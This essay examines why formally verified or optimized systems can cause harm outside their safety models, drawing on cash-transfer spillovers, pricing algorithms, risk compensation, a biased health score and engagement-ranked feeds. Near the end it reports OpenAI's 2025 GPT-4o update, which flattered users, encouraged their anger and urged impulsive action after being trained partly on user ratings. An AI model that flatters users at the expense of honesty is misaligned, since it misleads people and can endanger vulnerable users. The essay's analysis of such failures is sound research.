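The explanation is food prices. According to a World Bank presentation of the study, the payments raised demand for food, but only perishable foods became more expensive, because traders cannot easily bring them in from elsewhere. These foods are rich in protein, which children need to grow. Families outside the scheme faced the higher prices without the extra income. The effects were larger in remote villages and where the scheme covered more households. In a 2018 version of the study, Filmer and colleagues estimated that village income rose by 9% on average, and by about 15% in the areas with the highest coverage.

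Prices of protein-rich foods rose by only 5% to 7%, so a model that allowed for increases of up to 10% would have met the containment condition. There would still have been hidden harm, because limiting food prices does not limit stunting, and the small price rise came with a large increase in stunting.

The scheme improved nutrition among recipients' children, so an evaluation limited to recipients would have looked favourable. To find its wider effects, researchers also had to measure the height of children the scheme was not meant to affect.

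### Cash transfers in Kenya

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022), a larger experiment with cash, found almost the opposite. It studied payments by the charity GiveDirectly to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. Each household received about $1,000, roughly three quarters of its annual spending. At their peak, the payments amounted to over 15% of the recipient villages' annual output.

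As in France, the researchers randomized at two levels. They divided 653 villages into groups and chose two thirds of the villages in some groups and one third in others. Every household with a thatched roof in a chosen village, about a third of households, received the money. The researchers then surveyed households and businesses and collected more than 320,000 prices in 61 markets.

About 18 months after the payments began, recipients were spending $339 a year more than they would have without the programme, and households that had received nothing were spending $335 more. Both are increases of about 13%, and the dollar figures, like the others below, are adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. The non-recipients' extra income came mostly from wages, as recipients spent their money at local businesses, which then paid more for labour. The non-recipients were not borrowing or living on gifts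 from recipients.

Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and the estimated increase was below 1% even in the months with the largest payments. Egger and colleagues tentatively suggest that local businesses had spare capacity. The owner was typically the only worker in a shop or mill, and businesses outside farming averaged 1.9 customers an hour, so many owners could probably have served more people without raising prices.

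A simple comparison of businesses in chosen and other villages showed no effect because both groups had gained. The difference in revenue was −$30 per household, which was indistinguishable from zero. Once the researchers allowed for spending that crossed village boundaries, they estimated gains of $322 in chosen villages and $237 in the others.

The researchers also estimated how often the money went round. Out of each extra dollar, a household spent about 76 cents on goods and services produced locally, which became somebody else's income. If everyone did the same, each dollar paid out would add

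0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ $3.20

to the local economy, a sum that stays finite because, as in the feedback loops of the charging example, the gain is below 1. Their fuller estimate was about $2.50. An earlier simulation for rural Kenya had predicted between $1.60 and $1.90. The new estimate lies outside that range but is too imprecise to refute it, since the researchers could not even rule out a value below $1 with much confidence.

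One unfavourable spillover was a slight rise in asset inequality within villages, partly because better-off households gained so much. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly, though the team registered its analysis plans in advance.

Programmes that gave cash to poor households in Kenya and the Philippines both raised local incomes substantially, but food prices rose by several percent in the Philippines and hardly at all in Kenya. Isolation explains some of the difference. The Kenyan villages were close together and near a main road, and prices of goods that are hard to transport rose slightly only in the most isolated markets. Research in Mexico also found small price effects except in remote villages. Egger and colleagues leave it to future work to fully reconcile the results. A modeller who took a 1% limit on price increases from Kenya and applied it to the Philippines would have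 been wrong by a factor of at least five.

### Prices set by algorithms

People, rather than an optimizer, designed the programmes in France, the Philippines and Kenya. Pricing software is closer to a verified plan, because it searches for the most profitable prices and keeps adjusting them as it learns.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied such software at German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. German stations have to report their prices publicly, so both researchers and competing algorithms can follow every change. The researchers did not know which stations used the software, and inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four signs they looked for:

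- how many times a day a station changed its price;
- how fast it responded to competitors;
- how it responded to the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, most in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often encourage or subsidize new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%.

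The effect on margins depended strongly on competitors. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some stations adopted it, but if all did, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues estimated margin increases of 9% for the average station outside monopoly markets and 28% for pairs in which both stations adopted. The size of the estimates therefore depends on the details of the analysis, but the pattern was the same in both versions.

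A 40% higher margin raises the pump price by much less than 40%. If a litre sells for €1.40 and the station keeps 8 cents of that, the price rises by about 3 cents, or 2%.

To explain the pattern, Clark and Ershov point out that once all the stations in a market had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. If competitors match a cut at once, it attracts few customers and lowers everybody's margin, so there is little benefit in cutting prices. This resembles collusion, though Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the firms. Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that fast algorithms can, in theory, also support high prices without the usual collusive strategies. In their model, one firm's better technology can be enough to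 raise prices for all firms, which did not happen in the small German markets.

This case shows a weakness in checking outputs one at a time. Let a₁ be the software at one station and a₂ the software at the station across the road. A verifier that checks a₁ treats a₂ as part of the omitted variables u. A trial at the first station would show no increase in margins, and that result would be accurate as long as the second station kept its old method. When the second station's owner buys the same product after a similar check, drivers pay more, even though neither check contained a mistake.

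Competition authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, as Clark and Ershov suggest, and look for strategies that punish price cuts. The test would also have to simulate the other firms' algorithms, including the case where all the firms use one supplier, which may let the supplier coordinate their prices. Landlords in the United States faced claims of such coordination in more than 20 lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023 over RealPage's rental software.

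### Policies learned on simulated people

Another way to deal with the Lucas critique is to let simulated people adapt while an AI searches for a policy. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses for income, while an AI planner set their income tax rates. Both the workers and the planner used reinforcement learning, so the workers changed their behaviour whenever the planner changed the taxes. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax bills. The planner's taxes still balanced equality and productivity better than the standard schemes in the comparison.

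In Lucas's notation, the simulation improves on a fixed θ by working out a new θ for every λ. But the workers can respond only with actions that the simulation contains. They cannot emigrate, hide their income in a company or vote for another government, so the planner has no chance to learn about these responses, which a real population might make. The results are evidence that an optimizer can take responses into account once somebody has modelled them, but they don't show how large the unmodelled responses are.

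### Comparing the sizes

The table compares the size of each omitted response with the policy's intended effect. The limits in the last column are hypothetical, since nobody set them at the time.

| Case | Intended effect | Omitted response | Size relative to the intended effect | Would a cautious limit have held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit, calculated by Lucas | Firms invest more | Firms hurry to buy before the credit ends | About 3.5 times the forecast effect, on top of it | Yes, at seven times the forecast, if firms behave as in his model |
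| France, Crépon and colleagues | Participants find stable jobs | Others lose out on jobs | Part of the gain, with very little net benefit left | Probably, at one job lost for each job gained, but this promises no benefit |
| Philippines, Filmer and colleagues | Poor families have more money | Protein-rich foods cost 5–7% more, and stunting rises by 11 points among other children | No common unit | Yes for prices, at 10%, but it would not cover stunting |
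| Kenya, Egger and colleagues | Recipients spend $339 more a year | Other households spend $335 more, and prices rise by 0.1% | 99% per household | Yes for prices, at 1%, but not if it assumed no effect on others |
| Germany, Assad and colleagues | Stations earn higher margins | Competitors adopt the software too | All of it in markets with two or three stations | No, if it came from a trial at one station |

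The Kenyan figure of 99% understates the spillover, because households without a payment far outnumbered those with one. The census counted about 65,400 households in the area, so roughly 55,000 received no payment. Their extra spending, at $335 each, totaled about $18 million a year, five times the recipients' $3.6 million. But recipients had probably spent much of their money before the survey, so the ratio over the whole period would be lower.

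On this evidence, a modeller cannot assume that omitted responses are small. In three of the five cases they were about as large as the policy's intended effect, or larger, and in France they helped to cancel most of it. The sample is small, and it is unrepresentative because researchers choose to study spillovers where they expect to find them. But the doubling in the share of cars charging at once, which broke the charging plan, is not unusually large compared with these responses.

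Cautious limits did better than one might expect when they followed from the structure of the problem. A person placed in a job takes at most one job that somebody else might have had, provided the programme doesn't lead employers to cut jobs. Petrol stations that seek profit have no reason to charge more than a single owner of all of them would, so the single owner's price is a ceiling. These limits hold whatever people's habits are, but they are wide. The limit on jobs would allow a verifier to approve a programme that helps nobody on balance. Calculating the ceiling on petrol prices also requires knowing how drivers respond to them.

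Limits taken from past data or small trials were less reliable, because responses varied with the place and the number of people involved. An optimizer may make this worse by favouring plans whose results the model predicts too optimistically. How strongly people responded to a typical past policy may be a poor guide to how strongly they will respond to an optimized one.

The grid operator could run a better trial based on the French design, offering the cheap hour to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of owners in different districts and measuring how the load changes as the share grows. Some districts would have to reach 100%, because the German stations showed no effect until every competitor had adopted. The operator would also need to choose districts far enough apart to avoid the problem in Kenya, where the comparison villages had gained as well. Even with distant districts, the comparison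 would miss a rise in household bills if the supplier spread the cost of the cheap hour over all its customers, because bills would also rise in the districts without one.

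## Whether people take more risks with a system they believe is safe

The spillovers in the previous section were responses to what a policy did. People may also change their behaviour simply because a verified output comes with a guarantee of safety. If the world model estimates operators' caution from records that predate the guarantee, this change can make the proved statement false. The third disagreement about verified outputs is over how much of a safety gain people cancel out by being less careful.

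### Three ways to lose a safety gain

Risk compensation means being less careful because one believes one is better protected. For example, a grid operator might run the grid closer to its limit after seeing a proof that a charging plan is safe. Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely because it seems reliable, so that a person who used to catch its mistakes now misses them. Wider use, meaning using the system more often or in new places, can increase total harm even if everyone is as careful as before, because there are more occasions for something to go wrong.

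A simple formula keeps these apart. Let n be the number of uses a year, p the chance that a use goes wrong, and m the chance that nobody notices in time. The expected number of harmful events is

H = n × p × m.

Wider use raises the number of plans (n), risk compensation raises the share that contain a dangerous fault (p), and complacency raises the share of those faults that staff miss (m). In an invented example, an operator starts with 1,000 unverified plans a year, 10% of them contain a dangerous fault, and staff miss a fifth of the faults.

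| Situation | n | p | m | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before verification | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Verified plans, same behaviour | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 2 |
| Use also triples | 3,000 | 1% | 20% | 6 |
| Staff also check less | 3,000 | 1% | 60% | 18 |
| Operator also takes more risks | 3,000 | 1.5% | 60% | 27 |

Verification cuts harm per use by 90%. If use triples, total harm is still 70% lower than at the start, and it returns to its original level only when use reaches ten times the original amount. In general, if a system cuts harm per use by a fraction r, the gain disappears when use grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). None of the three changes in the table would cancel the gain by itself, but together they leave more harm than before.

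The table treats the 2,000 extra uses as new activity. If they instead replace other operators' unverified plans, which would have caused 40 harmful events a year, the wider use is an improvement. The result therefore depends on what people would otherwise have done, not only on the number of uses.

Wider use can add to emissions. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, cites an estimate that autonomous electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gases over their full life cycle than ordinary electric cars, even though automation is supposed to make each mile more efficient. Only part of that increase comes from extra driving, because the estimate also includes manufacturing and new infrastructure.

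### Car safety rules and seat belts

The best-known research on risk compensation is about driving. In the mid to late 1960s, the American government began to require safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, and energy-absorbing steering columns among them. The economist Sam Peltzman compared road deaths with economic and other trends to find out whether the rules had worked. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident about, which was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

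Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks, so that additional deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he was more cautious about the risk-taking, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Leon Robertson, who had criticized Peltzman's analysis in 1977, later used more detailed data on 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 (*Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, 1981). Cars that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation predicts more.

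Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied seat belts alone, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists don't wear seat belts, so belts can affect their deaths only by changing how other people drive. If belts made drivers careless, their deaths should rise with belt use.

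In the raw data, deaths among people outside the car rose with seat belt use, but so did deaths among occupants. Cohen and Einav attribute this to reverse causation, since people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. They therefore used only the changes in belt use that came from new laws. A law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, or about 22 if the police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. On this analysis, belts clearly reduced deaths among occupants and had no significant effect on deaths among other people.

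The result does not rule out a small effect. If the true effect were at the upper end of the 95% range for people outside the car and at the central estimate for occupants, additional deaths outside would cancel about a fifth of the lives saved inside in one version of the analysis and about two fifths in another. Both figures are well below the full offset that Peltzman reported.

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reproduced the original estimates for occupants and added 22 years of data. Their updated finding is that the stricter laws are associated with 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications.

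Reverse causation could also mislead anyone who studies verified AI. Firms with the most dangerous tasks have the most reason to buy verified systems, so they may have more accidents than other firms even if the systems work and nobody becomes careless.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, which usually shortens the stopping distance and lets the driver keep steering. One forecast based on German crash records was that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

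In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl report a test of whether drivers would cancel this benefit. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without the brakes and recorded their accidents from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment matters because reckless drivers may be more likely to buy a car with better brakes. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, recounts that some types of crash became less common and others more common, with no change in the total. Evans adds that the additional crashes were less severe than the ones prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm, though by less than engineers had expected.

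Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated. One was driving inattentively because they felt safer, which shows that risk compensation and complacency can overlap. Another was overestimating how safe the brakes made them in certain conditions.

An American experiment found no evidence that drivers took more risks with anti-lock brakes. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent cars fitted with sensors to 12 commuters, who drove for one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without. The commuters believed the researchers were testing the recording equipment. The type of brake made no significant difference to their speed, acceleration, distance from the car in front or lane changes. Twelve drivers are too few to rule out a modest effect, although the study did detect differences between younger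 and older drivers.

Mazzae and colleagues also describe an earlier test-track study of 80 people. Drivers who had heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised hard braking with them drove faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. In a national survey, many people did not know what anti-lock brakes did, and 18% did not know whether their own car had them. People can hardly compensate for protection they don't know about, so this lack of awareness may explain part of the disagreement. It also suggests that an advertised guarantee could have a larger effect than one that users never notice.

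### When people compensate

Evans summarizes such results with a single number, f:

actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes behaviour.

If f is 0, people's reactions make no difference. If it is −1, they cancel the whole gain, and if it is below −1, the measure does harm. Evans estimates that f for seat belt laws is between −0.1 and 0.2, so the laws may have made drivers slightly more careful. In an experiment on pulling out in front of an oncoming car, a more powerful car gave drivers an extra half second of safety margin. They used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, which corresponds to an f of about −0.74.

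Painting pedestrian crossings may have made them more dangerous. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behaviour justified. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the crossings may have contributed, but it is relevant to safety labels because a label, like paint, gives no physical protection.

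*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the argument to AI. It suggests that seat belts and other safety features can lead people to take more risks, and concludes that developers must judge an AI model's safety as part of the larger system of people and institutions that uses it. Seat belts are a poor example, given what Cohen and Einav found, but the conclusion does not depend on that example.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a review by James Hedlund, which found that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks in some settings but not in others. Their response depends on whether they can see the measure, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a motive to behave differently, and how much control they have over the situation.

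A grid operator with a verified charging plan meets all four conditions. The operator knows about the proof, has reason to think it important, can earn money from unused capacity and decides how to use that capacity. The plan's predicted peak is 780 MW on a grid that can carry 900 MW. Suppose the operator sells 100 MW of the difference to a new factory. The predicted peak rises to 880 MW, and the proof still succeeds when repeated with the factory included. But the grid now fails when about 43% of the cars charge at the same time, instead of about 57%. The spare capacity protected against mistakes in the model, and repeating the proof does not reveal that this protection has shrunk, because the proof assumes that the model is right.

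### Advice from AI with a safety label

At least one experiment has directly tested the label "formally verified". In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest it. One group got an automated adviser with no further information, a second got one that an agency had certified as unbiased, a third got one with a formal proof that it considered the client's preferences, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

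Tausch and colleagues expected trust and the amount invested to be higher with the certified adviser than with the unlabelled one, and highest with the verified one. The labels had almost no effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the verified adviser, at €65,000 compared with €50,000, but they report this only as a description of the sample. They also give the sum available as €10,000, which is less than either median, so the amounts are unreliable.

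The experiment is too small to settle the question. With about 130 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would often miss a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The participants were also investing imaginary money, so they lost nothing by deciding carelessly.

It is also unclear whether investing more would have been a mistake. Tausch and colleagues give an example of what such a proof might establish:

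for every client x, if x is averse to risk, the adviser recommends a low-risk portfolio.

The proof removes a real danger, so a client might reasonably hand over more money. But it does not cover how markets affect a low-risk portfolio. A client who takes "verified" to mean that the investment cannot fail would be trusting the proof too much.

Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust far more than the labels did. If this holds outside the experiment, operators may gradually become overconfident as a verified system works well for months, and a study of first impressions would miss this change.

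Warnings may not correct the overconfidence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that tended to flatter them. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect on how they saw it. Stronger warnings made it seem less objective but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. Operators might likewise read a list of a proof's assumptions and then carry on as before.

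A better test of the verified label would measure what real operators do. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, has a useful design for this. Some participants see the correct label for the source of the advice, some see no label and some see a wrong one, which separates the effect of the label from the effect of the advice. In the grid version, some operators would receive verified plans and others unverified ones, with the labels varied in the same way. The researchers would simulate a grid with faults outside the proof's scope and record how many plans the operators checked, how much spare capacity they kept, and whether they used the system for new tasks. The test should last for months so that operators get used to the system.

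The researchers would need about 1,100 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share who miss a planted fault from 20% without the label to 25% with it. That many grid operators would be hard to recruit, so each person would probably have to handle many plans.

### Partial compensation and rare disasters

Supporters of verification can reply that compensation is usually partial and that a modeller can allow for it. The road evidence mostly supports them. In 1949, the statistician R. J. Smeed accepted that drivers would nearly always use up some of the benefit of better roads, but saw no reason why they should use up exactly all of it. A cautious model could let f take any value in a range, just as it allows for a set of possible behaviours.

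However, a partial response can matter a lot when the expected gain is large. Suppose again that verification would cut harm per use by 90% if nobody changed their behaviour.

| f | Actual cut in harm per use | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 times |
| −0.1 | 81% | 5.3 times |
| −0.3 | 63% | 2.7 times |
| −0.74 | 23% | 1.3 times |

Losing a tenth of the gain nearly doubles the remaining harm, from 10% to 19% of the original level. If f is −0.3, tripling the use leaves more total harm than before. If the modeller's range for f includes −1, the proof does not guarantee any improvement.

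The reply works best for frequent harms, because they provide the data to estimate f. American roads had about 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 other deaths a year when Cohen and Einav did their analysis, and their estimate for people outside the car was still imprecise. For a rare disaster, there may be no data. Suppose 20 grids each have a 1% chance of a major blackout per year. Verification should cut this to 0.1%, but the operators relax other precautions, so the true figure is 0.5%. There is still a 37% chance that none of the grids has a major blackout in ten years, compared with 82% if the operators had stayed careful. Ten years without a blackout would therefore be weak evidence about whether the operators had stayed careful, and it would probably make them more confident.

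Compensation can also replace common small harms with rare large ones. Suppose the charging plan saves £900,000 a year by preventing minor faults, but selling spare capacity raises the annual chance of a £500 million blackout from 0.1% to 0.4%. The expected cost of blackouts rises by £1.5 million a year, more than the saving, but the accounts would show only the saving in the 99.6% of years without a blackout.

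For these harms, it may be easier to restrict what operators can do than to predict what they will do. A regulator could write the spare capacity into the specification by requiring that the load plus a reserve of 100 MW never exceed 900 MW. With the reserve included, the original plan would still pass at 880 MW, but the plan with the new factory would come to 980 MW and fail. The operator could still respond to the proof by cutting the staff who watch the grid, unless the regulator had restricted that too.

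## Deployed optimizers that met their targets and did harm elsewhere

The fourth disagreement about verified outputs is over how large their effects are, in practice, on parts of the world the safety model leaves out. These effects do harm while the proved statement stays true, unlike carelessness by operators, which can lead to a proved statement turning out to be false.

Verified AI plans have too short a record to show how they affect what their safety models leave out, so this section looks at four ordinary systems that optimized for a stated target. None was formally verified, but each did harm that its target did not cover. German pricing software, for example, raised petrol stations' margins at drivers' expense.

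### A health-risk score that predicted costs

American health systems use software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, which Government Technology identifies as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. Patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

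The software met its target of predicting patients' costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little difference between the groups at any score.

The target was the cost of care, which left out how ill people were. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year because they received less of it. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses, but care for one will cost $10,000 next year and care for the other $8,200. A perfect cost forecast would still give the first patient the higher score, so greater accuracy would not have removed the bias.

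At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients near the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software covers 70 million patients a year according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, and about 100 million according to PBS.

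A better target would probably have closed only part of this gap. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total costs and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic illnesses. The study measured whom the score selected, but not how many people became sicker because it passed them over. The researchers ruled out a large effect of the programme on patients' health measures within the same year, so the short-term damage to health may have been smaller than the gap in programme places suggests.

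Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the score, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The researchers found the bias by linking scores from 2013 to 2015 with the diagnoses and laboratory tests of almost 50,000 patients at one academic hospital. Outsiders can rarely do this because most such algorithms are proprietary. But the developers could have foreseen the problem, since researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades. Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend drawing a causal diagram before building a model, and a diagram for this score would have had to include access to care as a cause of spending.

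A small sample might also have been enough to detect the biased target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a later method that did so with 1,024 patient records, 3% of the data available. However, the method compared costs with other possible targets, including chronic illnesses, so it needed data on those too.

In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not address whether the software was discriminatory. PBS reported that a version retrained on patients' health data reduced the bias by 84%. That figure comes from the researchers' test and does not show what hospitals use now.

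### Social feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies rank posts by predicting what each user will do with them. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this feed than with a chronological one, which lists the newest tweets from the accounts they follow.

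In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured some of what the target omitted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed before the users could see them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences between the ratings of the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

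| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

A change of −0.17 is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, it would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. Participants also slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and its tweets made them happier as well as angrier. The clearest failure was in politics, where the ranking favoured tweets that people said they wanted less.

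An experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Andrew Guess and others (2023) found that ranking had no significant effect on users' general hostility towards the other party, which the researchers measured between two weeks and three months after the start. Both results could be right, because the feeling a tweet provokes may soon fade. But neither experiment could show how ranking changes what people write. If people have learned that angry posts attract attention, the posts in the chronological feed will be angrier too, and comparing the two feeds will understate the effect of ranking.

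There is less direct evidence about Facebook's best-known change, made in January 2018, which favoured posts that set off comments and reshares among friends. In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal memos in which Facebook's own researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage. The company denied that its ranking was the source of wider political divisions. The memos do not measure the change's effect on society as a controlled experiment could.

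Changing the target can create a new omission. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions available might get different results.

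Twitter had some reason to expect this harm. Researchers reported in 2017 that moral and emotional tweets spread further, although they could not separate the effect of ranking from people's choice of whom to follow. But predictions about feeds have also been wrong. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas many researchers had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there. According to Milli and colleagues, engagement remains the main target for ranking partly because platforms seldom learn what users say they want.

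### Software that schedules shop workers

Shops use scheduling software to match the number of staff to the number of customers. The software typically starts from sales or visitor numbers for the same week a year earlier and adjusts them for trends and the weather. It then converts the forecast into hours of work, assigns hours to full-time staff and divides the rest among part-timers.

The evidence that this software met its target is weaker than for the health score. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) found in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* that changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours at the clothing chain Gap. Headquarters caused much of the rest by changing deliveries and promotions at short notice. But cutting hours did help retailers' headquarters meet their quarterly targets for labour costs.

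The software did not account for the harm that unstable schedules do to workers. In a 2016 national survey, 80% of hourly workers reported that their hours changed from week to week, by an average of 38% of their usual hours, and 40% knew their schedule a week or less in advance. In the Gap stores, the standard deviation of an employee's weekly hours averaged 71% of the mean. For somebody who works 20 hours a week on average, that is about 14 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, average pay would be $300 a week with a standard deviation of $213. Workers' sleep also suffered. One manager described bringing in four people at 3 a.m. for a delivery, though the delivery schedule was mainly at fault.

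Williams and colleagues ran an experiment in 28 Gap stores from November 2015 to August 2016 to find out whether steadier schedules would hurt business. They randomly chose 19 stores to use more regular shifts, an app for swapping shifts and several other measures, including a soft guarantee of 20 hours a week for some part-timers. Median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of work by 5%. Over 35 weeks, the stores took in an estimated $2.9 million more, for about $31,200 in direct costs.

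Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) later published a fuller analysis of the experiment, with a lower estimate of the sales gain. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports that the analysis found a 3.3% rise in sales and a 1.8% saving in labour, which together raised productivity by 5.1%.

The gains for workers were modest. Relative variation in hours fell by 4% for an employee with average experience, most part-timers got no extra hours, and overall staff turnover did not fall. The researchers later reported potential health benefits. The stores adopted several measures at once, and the comparison stores already had to publish schedules two weeks ahead, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the software.

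The software's forecasts could hide the losses. Suppose a shop could sell $107,000 of clothes a week with steady staff but sells $100,000 because its schedules are poor. Next year's forecast starts from $100,000, the software assigns hours to match, and the shop again sells about $100,000. The forecast looks accurate, although the shop loses $7,000 in sales every week.

Many people had reason to expect these costs. By 2005, research had linked unstable schedules to high staff turnover, and articles promoted scheduling software to retailers in 2006 and 2007. Store managers saw the problems daily, but some people at headquarters dismissed their complaints as "emotional scheduling", an idea software vendors encouraged.

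By early 2018, several places, including New York City, Seattle, San Francisco and Oregon, had passed scheduling laws, which typically set a minimum notice period and require extra pay for late changes. Gap had stopped scheduling tentative shifts that it could cancel a few hours beforehand, but after the experiment it shortened the notice period from two weeks to ten days. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that Gap had not committed to stable scheduling when the results came out.

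### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version did well in most of the company's tests and that the small group of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it.

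These measures did not cover sycophancy, which here means pleasing users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

Nobody has published a measurement of the resulting harm. OpenAI reported in its first post about the problem (copied on Longterm Wiki) that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not all of them used this version or asked for advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT celebrated hunger in its reply. Such an answer could be dangerous, but one example doesn't show how often people received one.

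The user ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI initially judged that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more prone to flattery. Testing each change separately can miss their combined effect, as with the petrol stations' pricing software.

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

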